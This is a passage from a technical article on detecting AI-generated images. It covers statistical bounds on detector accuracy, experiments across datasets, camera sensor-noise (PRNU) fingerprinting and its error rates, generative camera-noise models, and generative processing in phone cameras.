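These are upper bounds on the best detector's error, so some pairs of distributions are much easier to separate than the bounds imply. But the formula is exact only as the number of pixels approaches infinity, and for a million-pixel image it can be too optimistic. Suppose every pixel is either bright or dark, and each has a 50% chance of being bright in a real image and a 50.1% chance in a generated one. A real image has about 500,000 bright pixels and a generated one about 501,000, each with a standard deviation of 500. The table compares the formula with the true figures for this example and for a second one in which generated pixels have a 50.3% chance of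 being bright.

| TV per pixel | Fakes missed, by the formula | Fakes missed when 5% of real images are flagged | Best accuracy with equal numbers of real and fake images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 13.5% | 36% | 84% |
| 0.003 | 0.0000015% | 0.0007% | 99.9% |

Agarwal and Varshney also bound the average error over real and fake images by (1 − TV²)^(n/2), which is 0.61 in the first case and 0.011 in the second. The first bound is uninformative because random guessing has an average error of only 0.5.

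The way detection scales with image size is more reliable than either formula. The gap between the two average counts grows in proportion to the number of pixels, while the random variation grows only with its square root. A generator that makes images with four times as many pixels therefore has to halve its error per pixel to stay equally hard to detect. In a 32 × 32 image, with only 1,024 pixels, a TV of 0.001 per pixel would allow an accuracy of about 51%. Agarwal and Varshney conclude that a GAN would have to be extremely accurate to go undetected at very high resolution.

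### Where the calculation departs from real images

Pixels in a photograph are not independent, and Agarwal and Varshney assumed independence only to simplify the problem. Dependence usually reduces the evidence an image provides. If an image consisted of blocks of four identical pixels, a million pixels would provide only as much evidence as 250,000 independent ones. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* has a similar result for text. A detector needs more samples when they depend on earlier ones, and the stronger the dependence, the more it needs.

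Dependence can also help a detector, as with the two glued coins. If a generator gets only the arrangement of neighbouring pixels wrong, the TV for a single pixel is 0 and the bound is 1, but a detector that compares neighbours might catch every fake. Agarwal and Varshney extend their calculation to images made of several patches, such as eyes, mouth and hair, each with its own distribution. But they treat the patches as independent, so the calculation doesn't account for mismatches between them, such as a face whose eyes don't match.

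More pixels do not always bring the error down to zero. Schnell points out that extra material cannot make the best detector worse, but the error approaches zero only under further assumptions about how the two sources differ. For example, a generator whose only fault is that it never produces a certain tenth of real photographs has a TV of 0.1 whether the images have a thousand pixels or ten million.

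The bounds also assume that both distributions are known, whereas a real detector has to learn the difference from examples. *Rethinking Visual Provenance* (2026) notes that the formula gives the best possible accuracy but does not guarantee that a trained detector will reach it. According to *Likelihood-free hypothesis testing* (2022), a reliable decision takes about 1/TV² observations from the source in question, even when both distributions are known. With more observations than that, a detector can succeed with far less training data than it would need to estimate the distributions accurately.

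Gerber, Polyanskiy and colleagues (2023) confirmed this trade-off on images in *Kernel-Based Tests for Likelihood-Free Hypothesis Testing*. Their detector examined a group of images and decided whether all of them came from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, or whether some came from a diffusion model. Earlier experiments had shown that a group of only generated images could be too easy to recognise, so the researchers used groups in which about a third were generated. The detector needed fewer training examples when the group was larger.

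### One generator design on nineteen datasets

Aczel and colleagues tested how detection depends on the data a generator imitates. They took 19 image datasets, from handwritten digits to photographs of food, and converted all the images to 32 × 32 pixels. They trained a diffusion model on each dataset, using the same design and number of training steps. For each dataset, they then trained detectors on equal numbers of real and generated images. They call these detectors discriminators, but did not use them to train the generators.

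Aczel and colleagues trained six detector configurations, each five times from different random seeds, and averaged the results. Four of the configurations came from a small network with about 40,000 parameters and a larger one with about 520,000, each trained on either the image's pixels or its frequency spectrum. The other two used ResNet-18, a network already trained on ImageNet photographs. They trained only the last layer in one and fine-tuned all 11 million parameters in the other.

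They ranked the datasets by complexity. To measure it, they joined all the images in a dataset into one PNG file and divided the file's size by the uncompressed size. The ratio ran from 0.16 for the digits to 0.75 for a set of anime faces. The table gives average accuracy in per cent for three groups of datasets.

| Datasets | All six detectors | Small network, pixels | Small network, spectrum | Larger network, pixels | Fine-tuned ResNet-18 |
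|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four simple (digits, letters, Japanese characters, clothing) | 80 | 79 | 68 | 84 | 96 |
| Seven intermediate (such as house numbers, satellite images, blood cells) | 96 | 90 | 97 | 98 | 100 |
| Eight complex (such as CIFAR-10, food, anime faces) | 87 | 67 | 91 | 92 | 99 |

Averaged over the six detectors, accuracy was 76–82% on the simple datasets, 91–99% on the intermediate ones and 80–91% on the complex ones. Aczel and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy on simple data to the generator learning it almost perfectly, which leaves few errors to find. They argue that its errors on intermediate data are systematic and stand out, while the variety of the real images hides its errors on complex data.

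The last part of this explanation holds only for weak detectors. On CIFAR-10, the small network scored 57.7% on pixels and 98.5% on the spectra of the same images, while the fine-tuned ResNet scored 99.9%. The real and generated images were therefore almost completely separable, but the small network failed to learn the difference from pixels.

The simple datasets were harder even for the fine-tuned ResNet, which scored between 93.8% and 98.7% on them. But the FID scores give little support to the idea that the generators had learned these datasets almost perfectly. For handwritten digits, the FID between real training and validation images was 0.74, while the FID between generated and real images was 14.97. In all 19 datasets, the FID between generated and real images was at least three times the FID between the two real sets. FID also did not predict which generated images the detectors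 would catch. Generated blood cells had an FID of 9.35, lower than that of the generated digits, yet the six detectors averaged 97.5% on blood cells and 81.7% on digits.

Image size may explain part of the difference. All four simple datasets are greyscale, so each image has 1,024 values, compared with 3,072 for a colour image of the same size, which gives a detector less evidence to combine. Size does not explain all of it, because the same rise and fall appears among the eight greyscale datasets alone. Average accuracy was 80% on the four simple ones, 94% on the two intermediate ones and 83% on the two complex ones, though groups of two are small to base a pattern on.

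### More pixels or a worse generator

Aczel and colleagues tested the effect of image size directly, using one dataset, OrganAMNIST, which contains greyscale scans of organs. They trained generators and detectors at 32 × 32, 64 × 64 and 128 × 128 pixels. At 32 × 32 most detectors did comparatively badly, though the fine-tuned ResNet reached 96.8% accuracy. Accuracy rose slightly at 64 × 64, and at 128 × 128 every detector was very accurate.

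The calculation for independent pixels predicts this rise in accuracy, since the largest images have 16 times as many pixels as the smallest. But the generator also got worse as image size increased, as measured by FID. More pixels and larger errors would both raise accuracy, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Training detectors on 32 × 32 crops of the large images would help to separate them. If these detectors did no better than those trained on the small images, the generator's errors would probably be no worse in any one place, and the gain would come from having more pixels.

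Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Falsify* that most detectors either shrink an image to a fixed size, which can erase fine traces, or examine a single crop, which at 224 × 224 pixels covers only 5% of a million-pixel image. The researchers instead ran existing detectors on every tile of the full-size image and gave the most suspicious tiles the most weight. Without retraining, this raised the accuracy of Wang and colleagues' 2020 detector by over 20 percentage points on Midjourney images. A newer detector gained nearly 10 points on another test set.

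Judging an image by a few tiles, instead of adding up evidence over the whole image, risks false alarms. If each of 20 tiles in a real photograph had an independent 1% chance of looking generated, 18% of real photographs would have at least one such tile. In these two tests, the gain from catching more fakes was clearly larger than any loss from false alarms.

### Whether detectors must lose

In *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection*, Aczel and colleagues argue that generators can keep improving until they match the real distribution, and they think detectors will probably lose eventually.

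Their proof that detection fails applies only when the two distributions are exactly equal, and it does not show that any generator reaches or approaches equality. A nearly perfect generator would also be hard to detect, because the best possible accuracy falls smoothly towards 50% as TV falls. But this TV is measured over whole images, and it can be large even when the difference per pixel is tiny. In the example with 50.1% bright pixels, it is 0.68. Generators could therefore become more accurate at each pixel every year and still be no harder to detect, if image sizes grew fast enough.

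The experiment doesn't show generators approaching equality either. The fine-tuned ResNet was at least 99.2% accurate on 14 of the 19 datasets. Its lowest average accuracy, 93.8% on the Japanese characters, implies a TV of at least 0.88. These results come from one small generator design and, as Aczel and colleagues acknowledge, are a snapshot. No generator was retrained after the detectors had found its errors, so the experiment didn't test an arms race. Pathak and Dufour did run one, over five rounds, and the last detectors still caught most of the newest images.

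Current commercial generators are a harder test. In *REALIS*, Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026) collected images from 42 text-to-image models, using prompts that described real photographs so that the real and generated images would show similar things. For their hardest subset, they chose high-quality images from 16 generators, including Google's Nano Banana 2, and matched them closely with real photographs in content and appearance. On this subset, one detector as released had an AUC (the chance that it scores a random fake above a random real image) of 0.479, which is no better than guessing. After training on other REALIS images, it reached 0.869. No detector's AUC can exceed ½ + TV − TV²/2, so TV was at least 0.49. That is well below the 0.88 in the laboratory experiment, but a low AUC may reflect a weak detector as well as a good generator.

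In *Uncertainty in Authorship*, Ganie (2025) makes the same kind of argument for text and calls perfect detection mathematically impossible. Perfect detection is a very high standard, because even one text that could come from either a person or a machine rules it out. Ganie also makes the stronger claim that detection will become no better than guessing, because language models learn by reducing the divergence KL(P‖Q) between human and machine text, and the total variation distance (TV) is at most √(KL/2).

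The inequality is correct, but the divergence has to be that of the whole text, which is the sum of the contributions from each word. If a model's average divergence is 0.01 per word, the total for a 1,000-word text is 10. The inequality then gives an upper bound of 2.2 on TV, which is uninformative because TV can never exceed 1. To guarantee a TV below 0.1 for that text, the divergence would have to be under 0.00002 per word. Ganie assumes that models will converge on human writing as they grow, but does not show how close they are.

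### What compressed file size measures

The finding that intermediate datasets are the easiest depends partly on how Aczel and colleagues measured complexity. They repeated the ranking with other compression programs and found it similar overall, but some datasets moved a long way. The house numbers dataset has a ratio of 0.53 with PNG and 0.95 with Zstd, a general-purpose compressor, while CIFAR-10 has 0.70 and 0.97. Regrouping the datasets by the Zstd ranking, with the same group sizes, lowers the six detectors' average accuracy from 96% to 93% on the intermediate datasets and raises it from 87% to 90% on the complex ones. The simple group stays the same.

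Compressed size also mixes two kinds of variety. A file compresses badly if its images show many different things or contain random noise, which has no pattern for the program to use. *Minimum Description Length Clustering to Measure Meaningful Image Complexity* (Mahon and Lukasiewicz, 2023) compared several measures on images of pure noise and on ordinary pictures. Measured by JPEG compression, noise scored 0.57, ImageNet photographs 0.22 and handwritten digits 0.06. A perfect compressor would have the same problem, since almost any random string of bits is nearly incompressible.

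Mahon and Lukasiewicz designed a measure that separates the two. It sorts pixels into groups of similar values, then sorts small patches by the groups they contain, then does the same for larger patches. At each stage it uses more groups only if they shorten the total description of the image. In pure noise they never do, so the score is 0, compared with 0.50 for the digits and 0.80 for ImageNet. Adding a small amount of noise to photographs hardly changed their scores.

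The difference matters because noise is easier to generate than varied content. Aczel and colleagues acknowledge that random noise would count as highly complex by their measure, yet a program can reproduce it exactly by drawing random numbers. Photographs of thousands of different subjects might have the same compression ratio, but a generator would have to learn what each subject looks like. Camera noise also raises the ratio, so a dataset of photographs can count as complex because its subjects are varied or only because the pictures were taken in low light.

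## Camera noise and the sensor's fingerprint

Camera noise has several sources, and a generator can reproduce the noise from some much more easily than from others. Most of the noise changes with every exposure, but one part stays the same in every photograph a sensor takes.

### What one pixel records

Shot noise occurs because photons arrive independently. Its variance equals the average number of electrons they release in a pixel. A pixel that collects 100 electrons on average has a variance of 100, so its standard deviation is 10 electrons, or 10% of the signal. At 10,000 electrons, the standard deviation is 100, or 1% of the signal. Dark parts of a photograph therefore look grainier than bright ones.

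The electronics that measure the charge add read noise, which is about the same size in any light. Pixels also differ in sensitivity, and this fixed pattern, called photo-response non-uniformity (PRNU), multiplies the signal. In every photograph, a pixel that is 1% more sensitive than average records about 101 electrons instead of 100, or 10,100 instead of 10,000. Loison and colleagues note that the pattern differs even between cameras of the same model.

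The table gives the standard deviation from each source, in electrons, for an imaginary sensor with a read noise of 5 electrons and pixel sensitivities that vary by 1%.

| Average signal | Shot noise | Read noise | PRNU | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 5 | 10 | 34 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 5 | 100 | 142 |

The variances add, not the standard deviations. PRNU is negligible in the dark and as large as shot noise in the brightest row. Real sensors also have defective pixels, neighbouring pixels that affect one another, and a maximum pixel value.

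### Extracting the fingerprint

In 2006, Jan Lukáš, Jessica Fridrich and Miroslav Goljan showed how to identify a camera from its PRNU. Kirchner (2022), in *Sensor Fingerprints*, reviews the methods that followed. They rest on a simple model of a photograph:

I = I₀(1 + K) + θ

Here I is the recorded image, and I₀ is the image without noise. K is the PRNU, with one value for each pixel (0.01 for a pixel that is 1% too sensitive), and θ is all the other noise. An examiner uses the following procedure to test whether a certain camera took a questioned photograph.

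1. Collect several photographs from the camera, preferably of something plain and evenly lit, such as the sky.
2. Run a program that removes noise on each photograph, and subtract the result from the original. The difference, called the noise residual W, contains the noise and some traces of the scene.
3. Combine the residuals into an estimate of K. The 2006 method took a plain average. A later version, K̂ = ΣWI / ΣI², gives more weight to bright pixels, where PRNU is stronger.
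4. Remove patterns that many cameras share, such as those from the grid of colour filters, because they can cause false matches.
5. Extract the residual of the questioned photograph and calculate its correlation with K̂ multiplied by that photograph.

Averaging works because K is the same in every photograph, while shot noise and read noise vary at random and cancel out. The number of photographs needed depends on what they show. Kirchner thinks a few evenly lit ones are usually enough, while Farid recommends 10 to 20 in *Photo Forensics* (2015).

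A weak pattern is enough for a match. Suppose that the random noise in a residual is ten times as strong as the PRNU. The correlation between one residual and the true K is then about 0.10. For two unrelated patterns of a million pixels, the correlation is centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.001, so 0.10 is far beyond chance. If K is estimated from only five such photographs, the correlation falls to about 0.02, which is still more than 20 standard deviations from zero. Small differences add up over many pixels, as they did in Agarwal and Varshney's calculation.

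The comparison only works if each pixel lines up with the same pixel on the sensor. If the photograph may have been cropped, the program tries every possible shift and keeps the highest correlation. Each shift adds another chance of a false match, so examiners often use the peak-to-correlation energy, which is the square of that highest correlation divided by the average squared correlation at other shifts. The usual threshold for a match is 60.

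### How often cameras match

Goljan, Fridrich and Tomáš Filler chose that threshold in 2009, in *Large scale test of sensor fingerprint camera identification*, after testing over a million photographs from Flickr, taken with 6,896 cameras of 150 models. According to Kirchner, the method matched 97.62% of photographs to the right camera, with a false-alarm rate of 0.0024%. Even at that rate, an examiner who compared each photograph with all 6,896 cameras would get an average of about one false match for every six photographs.

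A score of 60 means the peak is almost eight times the typical correlation. If correlations between unrelated patterns arose only by chance and followed a bell curve, a peak that high would occur far less often than 0.0024% of the time. Most of the false alarms therefore probably came from features that different cameras share, or from photographs attributed to the wrong camera.

More recent match rates are lower. Croitoru, Hondru and Ionescu (2025), in *PRNU-Bench*, collected 12,960 photographs from 126 sensors in phones, tablets, webcams and other cameras, some released in 2024. They photographed an office from two opposite sides, estimated K for each camera from five pictures of one side, and tried to identify which camera took each picture of the other side, so similar scenery could not help. The table covers the 76 sensors they kept for testing. Guessing would put the right camera first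 about 1.3% of the time. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally common.

| Method | Right camera ranked first | Right camera in the top five | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic noise filter | 29.1% | 52.3% | 20.7% |
| Neural network as the noise filter | 59.0% | 75.2% | 17.6% |
| Croitoru and colleagues' method | 73.7% | 86.1% | 9.7% |

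A correlation multiplies the residual by the fingerprint at each pixel and adds up the products. Croitoru and colleagues instead fed the products to a second network, which can learn to weight some areas more than others. They combined the network's score with the ordinary correlation, at two image sizes.

An equal error rate of 9.7% is far too high for a search, because a photograph compared with the 75 wrong sensors would produce about seven false matches. Several things made this test harder than the one in 2009. Croitoru and colleagues used only five reference photographs, all of ordinary scenes, and they shrank the pictures, which blurs the pattern. With the neural filter and ordinary correlation, reducing the pictures from 1,400 to 768 pixels on each side cut first-place identifications from 59.0% to 13.3%. The processing inside modern phones may also have made the test harder. On an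 older collection of 73 cameras from 2004 to 2009, also with five reference photographs, the classic filter ranked the right camera first 44.3% of the time. The experiment doesn't separate these causes.

### The randomness a generator needs

A generator needs about as many random inputs as there are pixels to imitate shot noise from scratch, because the noise in each pixel is independent of the others. Noise with a standard deviation of two brightness levels requires about three bits of randomness per value, so the three million colour values in StyleGAN's largest images require more than nine million bits. StyleGAN's 512 starting numbers, at 32 bits each, supply only 16,384 bits, so it also needs the fresh noise at every layer.

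A network can stretch a few random numbers into many, but only up to a point. *Size-Noise Tradeoffs in Generative Networks* (2018) starts with a generator that receives one random number and has to spread its outputs evenly over a square. All its outputs lie on a curve. If the curve zigzags across the square 100 times, no point in the square is farther from the curve than about 0.5% of the square's width, which may be close enough. More zigzags require a larger network. Their number can grow as a power of the network's width, with an exponent proportional to the network's depth divided by its number of outputs. If the exponent equaled that ratio, it would be 10 for a 20-layer network with two outputs but only 0.00002 for one with a million outputs, so making the second network wider would hardly help.

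*Generative Adversarial Networks with Decoder-Encoder Output Noise* (2018) makes a related argument about the intrinsic dimension of a set of images, which is the number of independent ways they vary. A generator with fewer random inputs than this can never cover the whole real distribution. The paper uses 128 inputs. That may be enough for the content of small pictures, but independent noise in each pixel adds as many dimensions as there are pixels.

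Computers stretch short seeds into millions of random-looking numbers using pseudorandom generators like those in Chen and colleagues' proof. The noise that StyleGAN receives at each layer comes from such a program. A network could in principle contain one too, but ordinary training would have to produce it, so it is much easier to give the network the numbers.

To imitate one sensor's PRNU, a generator has to use that sensor's millions of sensitivity values in every image, so extra random numbers don't solve the problem.

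### Networks trained to imitate camera noise

Several groups have trained networks to add realistic noise to clean photographs. Most use the Smartphone Image Denoising Dataset (SIDD), which pairs thousands of noisy photographs from five phones with clean versions of the same scenes. Subtracting the clean version from the noisy one leaves the noise.

*Noise Flow* (Abdelhamed, Brubaker and Brown, 2019) uses a normalising flow, a network that turns simple random numbers into noise through a series of reversible steps. Some steps scale the noise according to the pixel's brightness, the ISO setting and the phone, and others are more flexible. Because every step is reversible, the researchers can calculate the probability the model assigns to any sample of real noise. Training raises that probability directly and needs no discriminator. The model has fewer than 2,500 parameters.

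They compared it with two older models on raw sensor data. One adds Gaussian noise of the same strength everywhere. The other uses the camera's noise profile, in which the variance rises linearly with brightness. The table gives the KL divergence between histograms of real and synthetic noise values, and the accuracy, in decibels, of a denoising network trained on each kind of noise and tested on real photographs. An increase of 3 decibels halves the mean squared error.

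| Training noise | KL from real noise | Denoising accuracy (decibels) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.394 | 43.63 |
| Camera's noise profile | 0.052 | 44.99 |
| Noise Flow | 0.008 | 48.52 |
| Real noise | – | 47.08 |

Much of the improvement came from adjusting the strength of the noise to each phone, which lowered the KL from 0.067 to 0.010.

A histogram records how often each noise value occurs but not where, so it misses errors in how the noise depends on brightness or neighbouring pixels. Noise Flow computes exact probabilities, and the log probability of real noise averaged 0.42 higher per pixel value under Noise Flow than under the camera's profile. The full divergence between real noise and the camera's profile must therefore be at least 0.42 per value, about eight times the 0.052 from the histograms. The calculation can't show how far Noise Flow itself is from real noise, because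 nobody knows the true probabilities.

The denoising scores don't directly measure realism either. The network trained on Noise Flow's noise did better than the one trained on real noise, and Abdelhamed and colleagues attribute this to the limited number of real examples. A perfect imitation would also have had this advantage, but Noise Flow could score well without being perfect.

Two years later, in *C2N*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2021) trained a generator to add noise to clean photographs while a discriminator compared the results with real noisy ones. The clean and noisy photographs did not have to show the same scenes. The generator draws random values at every pixel. One part transforms each pixel separately, and another mixes neighbouring pixels, because in-camera processing spreads noise between them. Adversarial training alone does not stop the generator from tinting the whole picture,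 so they added a penalty that keeps the average noise in each colour close to zero.

C2N's noise had a KL divergence of 0.1638 from real noise, only slightly better than plain Gaussian noise at 0.1746. An earlier adversarial model scored 0.4417. These figures can't be compared with Noise Flow's, because C2N imitates noise in finished photographs, which is more complicated than noise in raw data. *Supplementary Material for C2N* (2021) explains that the figures come from histograms, so they don't measure how well C2N matches the way neighbouring pixels vary together. Song and Rodríguez Muñoz used separate measures that cover this and the correlation between colours.

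Jang and colleagues also tested C2N on a known noise distribution by adding Gaussian noise of a fixed strength to clean pictures and training C2N to imitate it. A denoising network trained on the imitation was less accurate than one trained on the exact noise, by 0.52 decibels for weak noise, 0.17 for medium and 0.05 for strong. The adversarially trained generator came close, but a measurable difference remained even with this simple target.

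Later models mainly make it easier to imitate the noise of different cameras. *sRGB Real Noise Modeling via Noise-Aware Sampling with Normalizing Flows* (2026) describes one model for all five SIDD phones, with results comparable to an earlier system that needed a separate model for each. *Diffusion-Based sRGB Real Noise Generation via Prompt-Driven Noise Representation Learning* (2026) does the same with a diffusion model, on data from 34 camera configurations. *GuidNoise* (2025) needs only one pair of noisy and clean pictures as a guide, and can imitate the noise of cameras that were not in its training data.

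*SNIC* (2025) instead measures each camera's noise and tunes a model to it. It tested the model by running an existing denoising network, never trained on these cameras, on both synthetic and real noise. For an iPhone's main camera, the network's accuracy on the two differed by 1.89 decibels, compared with 5.33 decibels when the synthetic noise was generated from the standard noise profile.

### Plausible noise, a named camera and a shared pattern

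These models imitate the noise of a type of camera, but not the PRNU of one sensor. Noise Flow, for example, is trained on patches of 64 × 64 pixels without their positions on the sensor, so it can't learn which pixels are more sensitive than others. Whether an examiner would notice the missing PRNU depends on what they are trying to establish.

An examiner with a single image can check only whether its noise is plausible. The noise should grow with brightness and be correlated between neighbouring pixels as it is in a real camera. PRNU contributes to the growth by adding variance in bright areas. But one image does not show which part of a pixel's error is permanent, so a generator that draws a new pattern of sensitivities for every image could pass this check.

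If someone claims that a particular camera took the image, the examiner can compare the image with that camera's fingerprint. New random noise, however realistic, will not help a generator pass this test, because it would match the fingerprint no more often than a photograph from another camera does.

An examiner without the camera can still compare several images that supposedly came from it. In the earlier example, with random noise ten times as strong as the PRNU, the residuals of two photographs from the same sensor have a correlation of only about 0.01, but over a million pixels that is ten standard deviations from zero. Images generated separately, each with new noise, would show no such correlation. Investigators also use this method to sort large collections of photographs by camera. *Large-scale image clustering based on camera fingerprints* (2017) deals with a particularly hard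 version, in which there are many more cameras than photographs from each.

Even a generator that was perfect for single images could fail this comparison. Two photographs chosen at random from all the world's photographs almost never come from the same sensor, so a generator that matched the distribution of single photographs would almost never produce two with the same PRNU. A TV of 0 for single images does not guarantee a match for sets of images. To produce a convincing album, the generator would also have to match the distribution of albums, in which all the pictures share one pattern.

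### What a missing match means

A missing match is evidence against the named camera, as *Image Generation Models* (2026) describes it. At the error rates from 2009, the method misses 2.38% of genuine matches, so a missing match is about 42 times as likely if the image came from another source as it is if the named camera took it. A missing match is much weaker evidence that the image is synthetic, because the other source could be any other camera.

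A match is stronger evidence than a missing match. At the same error rates, a match is about 41,000 times as likely if the camera took the photograph as if it didn't, provided that nobody has forged the pattern. At PRNU-Bench's equal error rate of 9.7%, either result would change the odds by a factor of only about nine.

Genuine photographs can fail to match their camera's fingerprint for many reasons. Completely dark or overexposed pictures contain no measurable PRNU. Resizing moves the pattern out of alignment, and so does software that corrects lens distortion, because the correction changes with the zoom setting. Strong compression weakens the pattern, and phones that combine several exposures can disturb it. A program can search for the right alignment if the type of change is known, but Kirchner notes that camera makers rarely publish their designs.

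Editing a photograph with a generative model can also erase the fingerprint from parts that look unchanged. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) examined inpainting, in which a model fills in a selected area. The usual software passes the whole picture through an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it. The rebuilt picture loses fine sensor noise everywhere, and its correlation with the camera's PRNU disappears. The correlation remained intact where the original pixels were kept. The paper also found that synthetic noise with the right general statistics did not reproduce the camera's own pattern.

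When an editor changes only part of a picture, an examiner can locate the change with a program that slides a small window across the image and tests each position for the sensor's expected fingerprint. Each of these tests is less reliable than a test of the whole picture, because a window contains far fewer pixels.

The technique requires a reference to compare the image with. In an article from Binghamton University, Fridrich describes it as a tool for cases where examiners have the camera itself or several images from it. If they have only a single image of unknown origin, they have no fingerprint to look for.

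### Detectors built on noise residuals

Detectors of generated images usually have to judge a single image of unknown origin, but some still rely on sensor noise. *Advanced Synthetic Image Detection Using Hybrid Feature Extraction* (2026) describes a method that extracts "PRNU" from an image and feeds it to a neural network, on the premise that generated images have none. *AI-Generated Image Detection Using Machine Learning Techniques* (2026) tests a similar design on images from five generators.

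The name is slightly misleading, because nobody can separate PRNU from the rest of the noise in one photograph. The network receives the whole residual and learns whatever differs between the real and generated images in its training data. It therefore checks whether the noise is plausible, and programs can produce camera-like noise that misleads some detectors.

Other detectors use Noiseprint++, a network already trained to bring out the traces of camera processing and editing. *Effective Synthetic Image Detection via Noise Residual Clustering* (2026) applies it to real photographs, groups the results, and judges new images against those groups. The method needs no training on generated images, so it does not depend on the faults of any one generator. It is probably less reliable on real photographs from unfamiliar cameras or software, which may also fall outside the groups.

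In *Revealing the Implicit Noise-based Imprint of Generative Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to prepare their detector for generators that do not exist yet. They passed 2,000 real photographs through several diffusion models, measured how each model changed them, and described the changes statistically. They then drew random changes from a mixture of these descriptions and applied them to other real photographs, creating training examples that no actual generator had made. The detector combines Noiseprint++ with information about fine detail and about what the picture shows, so its results on new generators are not evidence about noise alone.

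In November 2026, Pilavcı, Mallet and colleagues improved a detector by removing information from the residual (*Out-of-Distribution AI-Generated Image Detection with Zero-Phase Deconvolution for Residual Whitening*). Generators leave characteristic correlations between neighbouring pixels, and a detector trained on one generator tends to rely on that generator's correlations. The team therefore measured the correlations between pixels within 32 × 32 patches of each residual and built a filter that cancels them. If neighbouring values tend to have the same sign, for example, the filter subtracts part of each neighbour. This is known as whitening because noise without such correlations is called white noise.

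They tested the method on nine diffusion models, with 997 images from each and 997 real photographs. They trained each detector on 600 real images and 600 from one generator, then tested it on images from the other eight. Using ordinary residuals instead of the original pixels raised average accuracy on the unfamiliar generators by 3.7 percentage points, and using whitened residuals raised it by 12.6. The gain was 31.8 points for the detector trained on DALL-E 2 and 19.9 for the one trained on DALL-E 3.

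A statistical comparison of the residuals helps explain the improvement. Before whitening, the generators' residuals differed in no consistent way. Afterwards, most of them were similar to one another and different from those of real photographs. Adobe Firefly and GLIDE, an early text-to-image model, became outliers, and the detectors worked poorly on them. Pilavcı and colleagues don't know why whitening failed to remove these two generators' patterns.

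If the noise in every image were Gaussian and had the same correlations throughout the picture, perfect whitening would leave real and generated noise identical. The detectors must therefore use something else, perhaps the way noise changes with brightness or from one part of a picture to another. A generator would have to reproduce these properties too. All the real photographs in the experiment came from one collection, RAISE, so some of the remaining difference may be specific to that collection rather than common to cameras in general.

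## Phone photographs that are partly made by neural networks

In *Deepfakes*, Keuper and Keuper (2025) say that over 90% of photographs come from phones, and argue that a phone computes a picture rather than taking it. A phone's small sensor records a noisy image. Software then removes or replaces much of the noise, and on some phones a neural network also adds detail. Real photographs can therefore become more like generated ones even if generators stay the same.

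### What processing does to sensor noise

Phones often take several exposures in quick succession and merge them. Averaging nine frames cuts random noise to a third. For the imaginary sensor in the previous section, with an average signal of 1,000 electrons, random noise would fall from 32 electrons to 11. PRNU would stay at 10 electrons if the phone did not move, because it is the same in every frame. Merging would then make the sensor's fingerprint easier to find.

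In practice the phone moves a little between frames, and the software shifts each frame to line up the scene, which misaligns the fingerprint. If all nine shifts differ, the merged picture contains nine displaced copies of the fingerprint, each only 1.1 electrons strong. Each copy is a tenth as strong as the remaining noise, whereas the fingerprint in a single frame is about a third as strong as the noise there.

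Vázquez-Padín, Pérez-González and Martín-Del-Río (2025), in *Diagonal Artifacts in Samsung Images*, measured such shifts using a faint diagonal pattern that some Samsung phones add to their pictures. In one merged photograph, the pattern in the top-left corner had moved by 5 pixels along one axis and 3 along the other. In the bottom-left corner, the shift along the second axis was 3 pixels in the opposite direction, so no single shift can realign the whole picture with the sensor.

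Other steps change the noise too. Denoising removes part of the fingerprint along with other noise. Enlarging a picture creates new pixels from their neighbours, which makes their noise correlated. Portrait mode blurs the background, which filters out PRNU, and then adds artificial noise. Vázquez-Padín and colleagues found the diagonal pattern throughout one portrait before the blurring, but not in the background afterwards. Much of the background noise in that portrait is therefore synthetic, although most people would still consider it a real photograph.

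Neural networks now do some of the image processing in phones. A network trained only to minimise its average error tends to produce blur, as in Blau and Michaeli's example. *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* (Masud, Punnappurath and colleagues, 2026) explains that many networks designed for phones are instead trained on a measure of perceived quality or, like generators, against a discriminator. These methods give sharper pictures but can also invent content.

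### Zoom that supplies its own detail

Invented edges and textures are mostly harmless, but Masud and colleagues, who work at Samsung and the University of Toronto, show cases where the content changes. On an enlarged licence plate, an R became an A, an M became an N, and an 8 looked like a B. An enlarged face had a different gaze and teeth. A program that brightened a dark picture made a QR code unreadable.

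Google put a generative model into the camera of the Pixel 10 Pro in 2025. The phone's telephoto lens magnifies five times, and software extends this to 100 times. Google says the phone captures several frames and uses generative AI to rebuild the distant image with "new, detail-rich pixels". According to Google's *See Pixel 10 Pro's new zoom tech in action*, this is done by a diffusion model that runs on the phone and needs only one step.

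At 100× zoom, the picture covers 1/20 of the telephoto lens's view in each direction, or 1/400 of its area. The sensor behind that lens has 48 million photodiodes, so only about 120,000 of them record the scene. A 12-megapixel picture would have 100 pixels for each of those photodiodes.

Early results varied. Android Authority published a picture of a passenger jet, taken at 100x zoom, with very thin wings, an engine detached from the wing and a nose that seemed stuck on. Tom's Guide's *I captured these 100x Pro Res Zoom photos with the Pixel 10* compared a picture of the moon with one from a telescope and found many of the craters convincing but not entirely accurate. Google does not apply the diffusion model to people.

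A better model would not solve this problem completely. Suppose a sensor reading fits an A and an R equally well. A model that has learned the distribution of licence plates perfectly should then draw each letter half the time, so half of its plates would be wrong even though all of them would be realistic. Zoomed pictures could therefore match the distribution of real photographs exactly, with a TV of 0, and still be unreliable records of what was in front of the camera.

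### Phones that match one another's fingerprints

Processing can also make two phones appear to have the same fingerprint. In *A leak in PRNU based source identification. Questioning fingerprint uniqueness*, Iuliani, Fontani and Piva (2020) collected almost 25,000 Flickr photographs from 372 phones of 45 models. They estimated each phone's fingerprint and compared it with pictures from other phones of the same model, using the usual threshold of 60.

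Most iPhones produced false matches in under 1% of comparisons, but the iPhone 11 Pro produced them in 8.5%. At one of the resolutions each phone offers, the rate was 18.1% for the Samsung Galaxy S10 and 28.6% for the Huawei P20 Pro. These two rates are thousands of times the false-alarm rate in the 2009 test. A higher threshold would not have solved the problem, because wrong phones often scored well above the right phone's median score.

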